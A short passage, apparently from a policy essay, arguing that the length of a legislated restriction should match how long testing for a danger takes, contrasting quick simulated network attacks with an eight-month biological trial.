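How long a restriction should last depends on how long it takes to test for the danger. Ninety days would be enough to repeat a simulated attack on a computer network many times. But the Boston trial took nearly eight months, so a 90-day restriction over biological weapons would expire long before a similar trial could produce results. The legislature would have to allow a longer restriction for biology or accept a decision based on weaker evidence, such as written tests and expert judgement.
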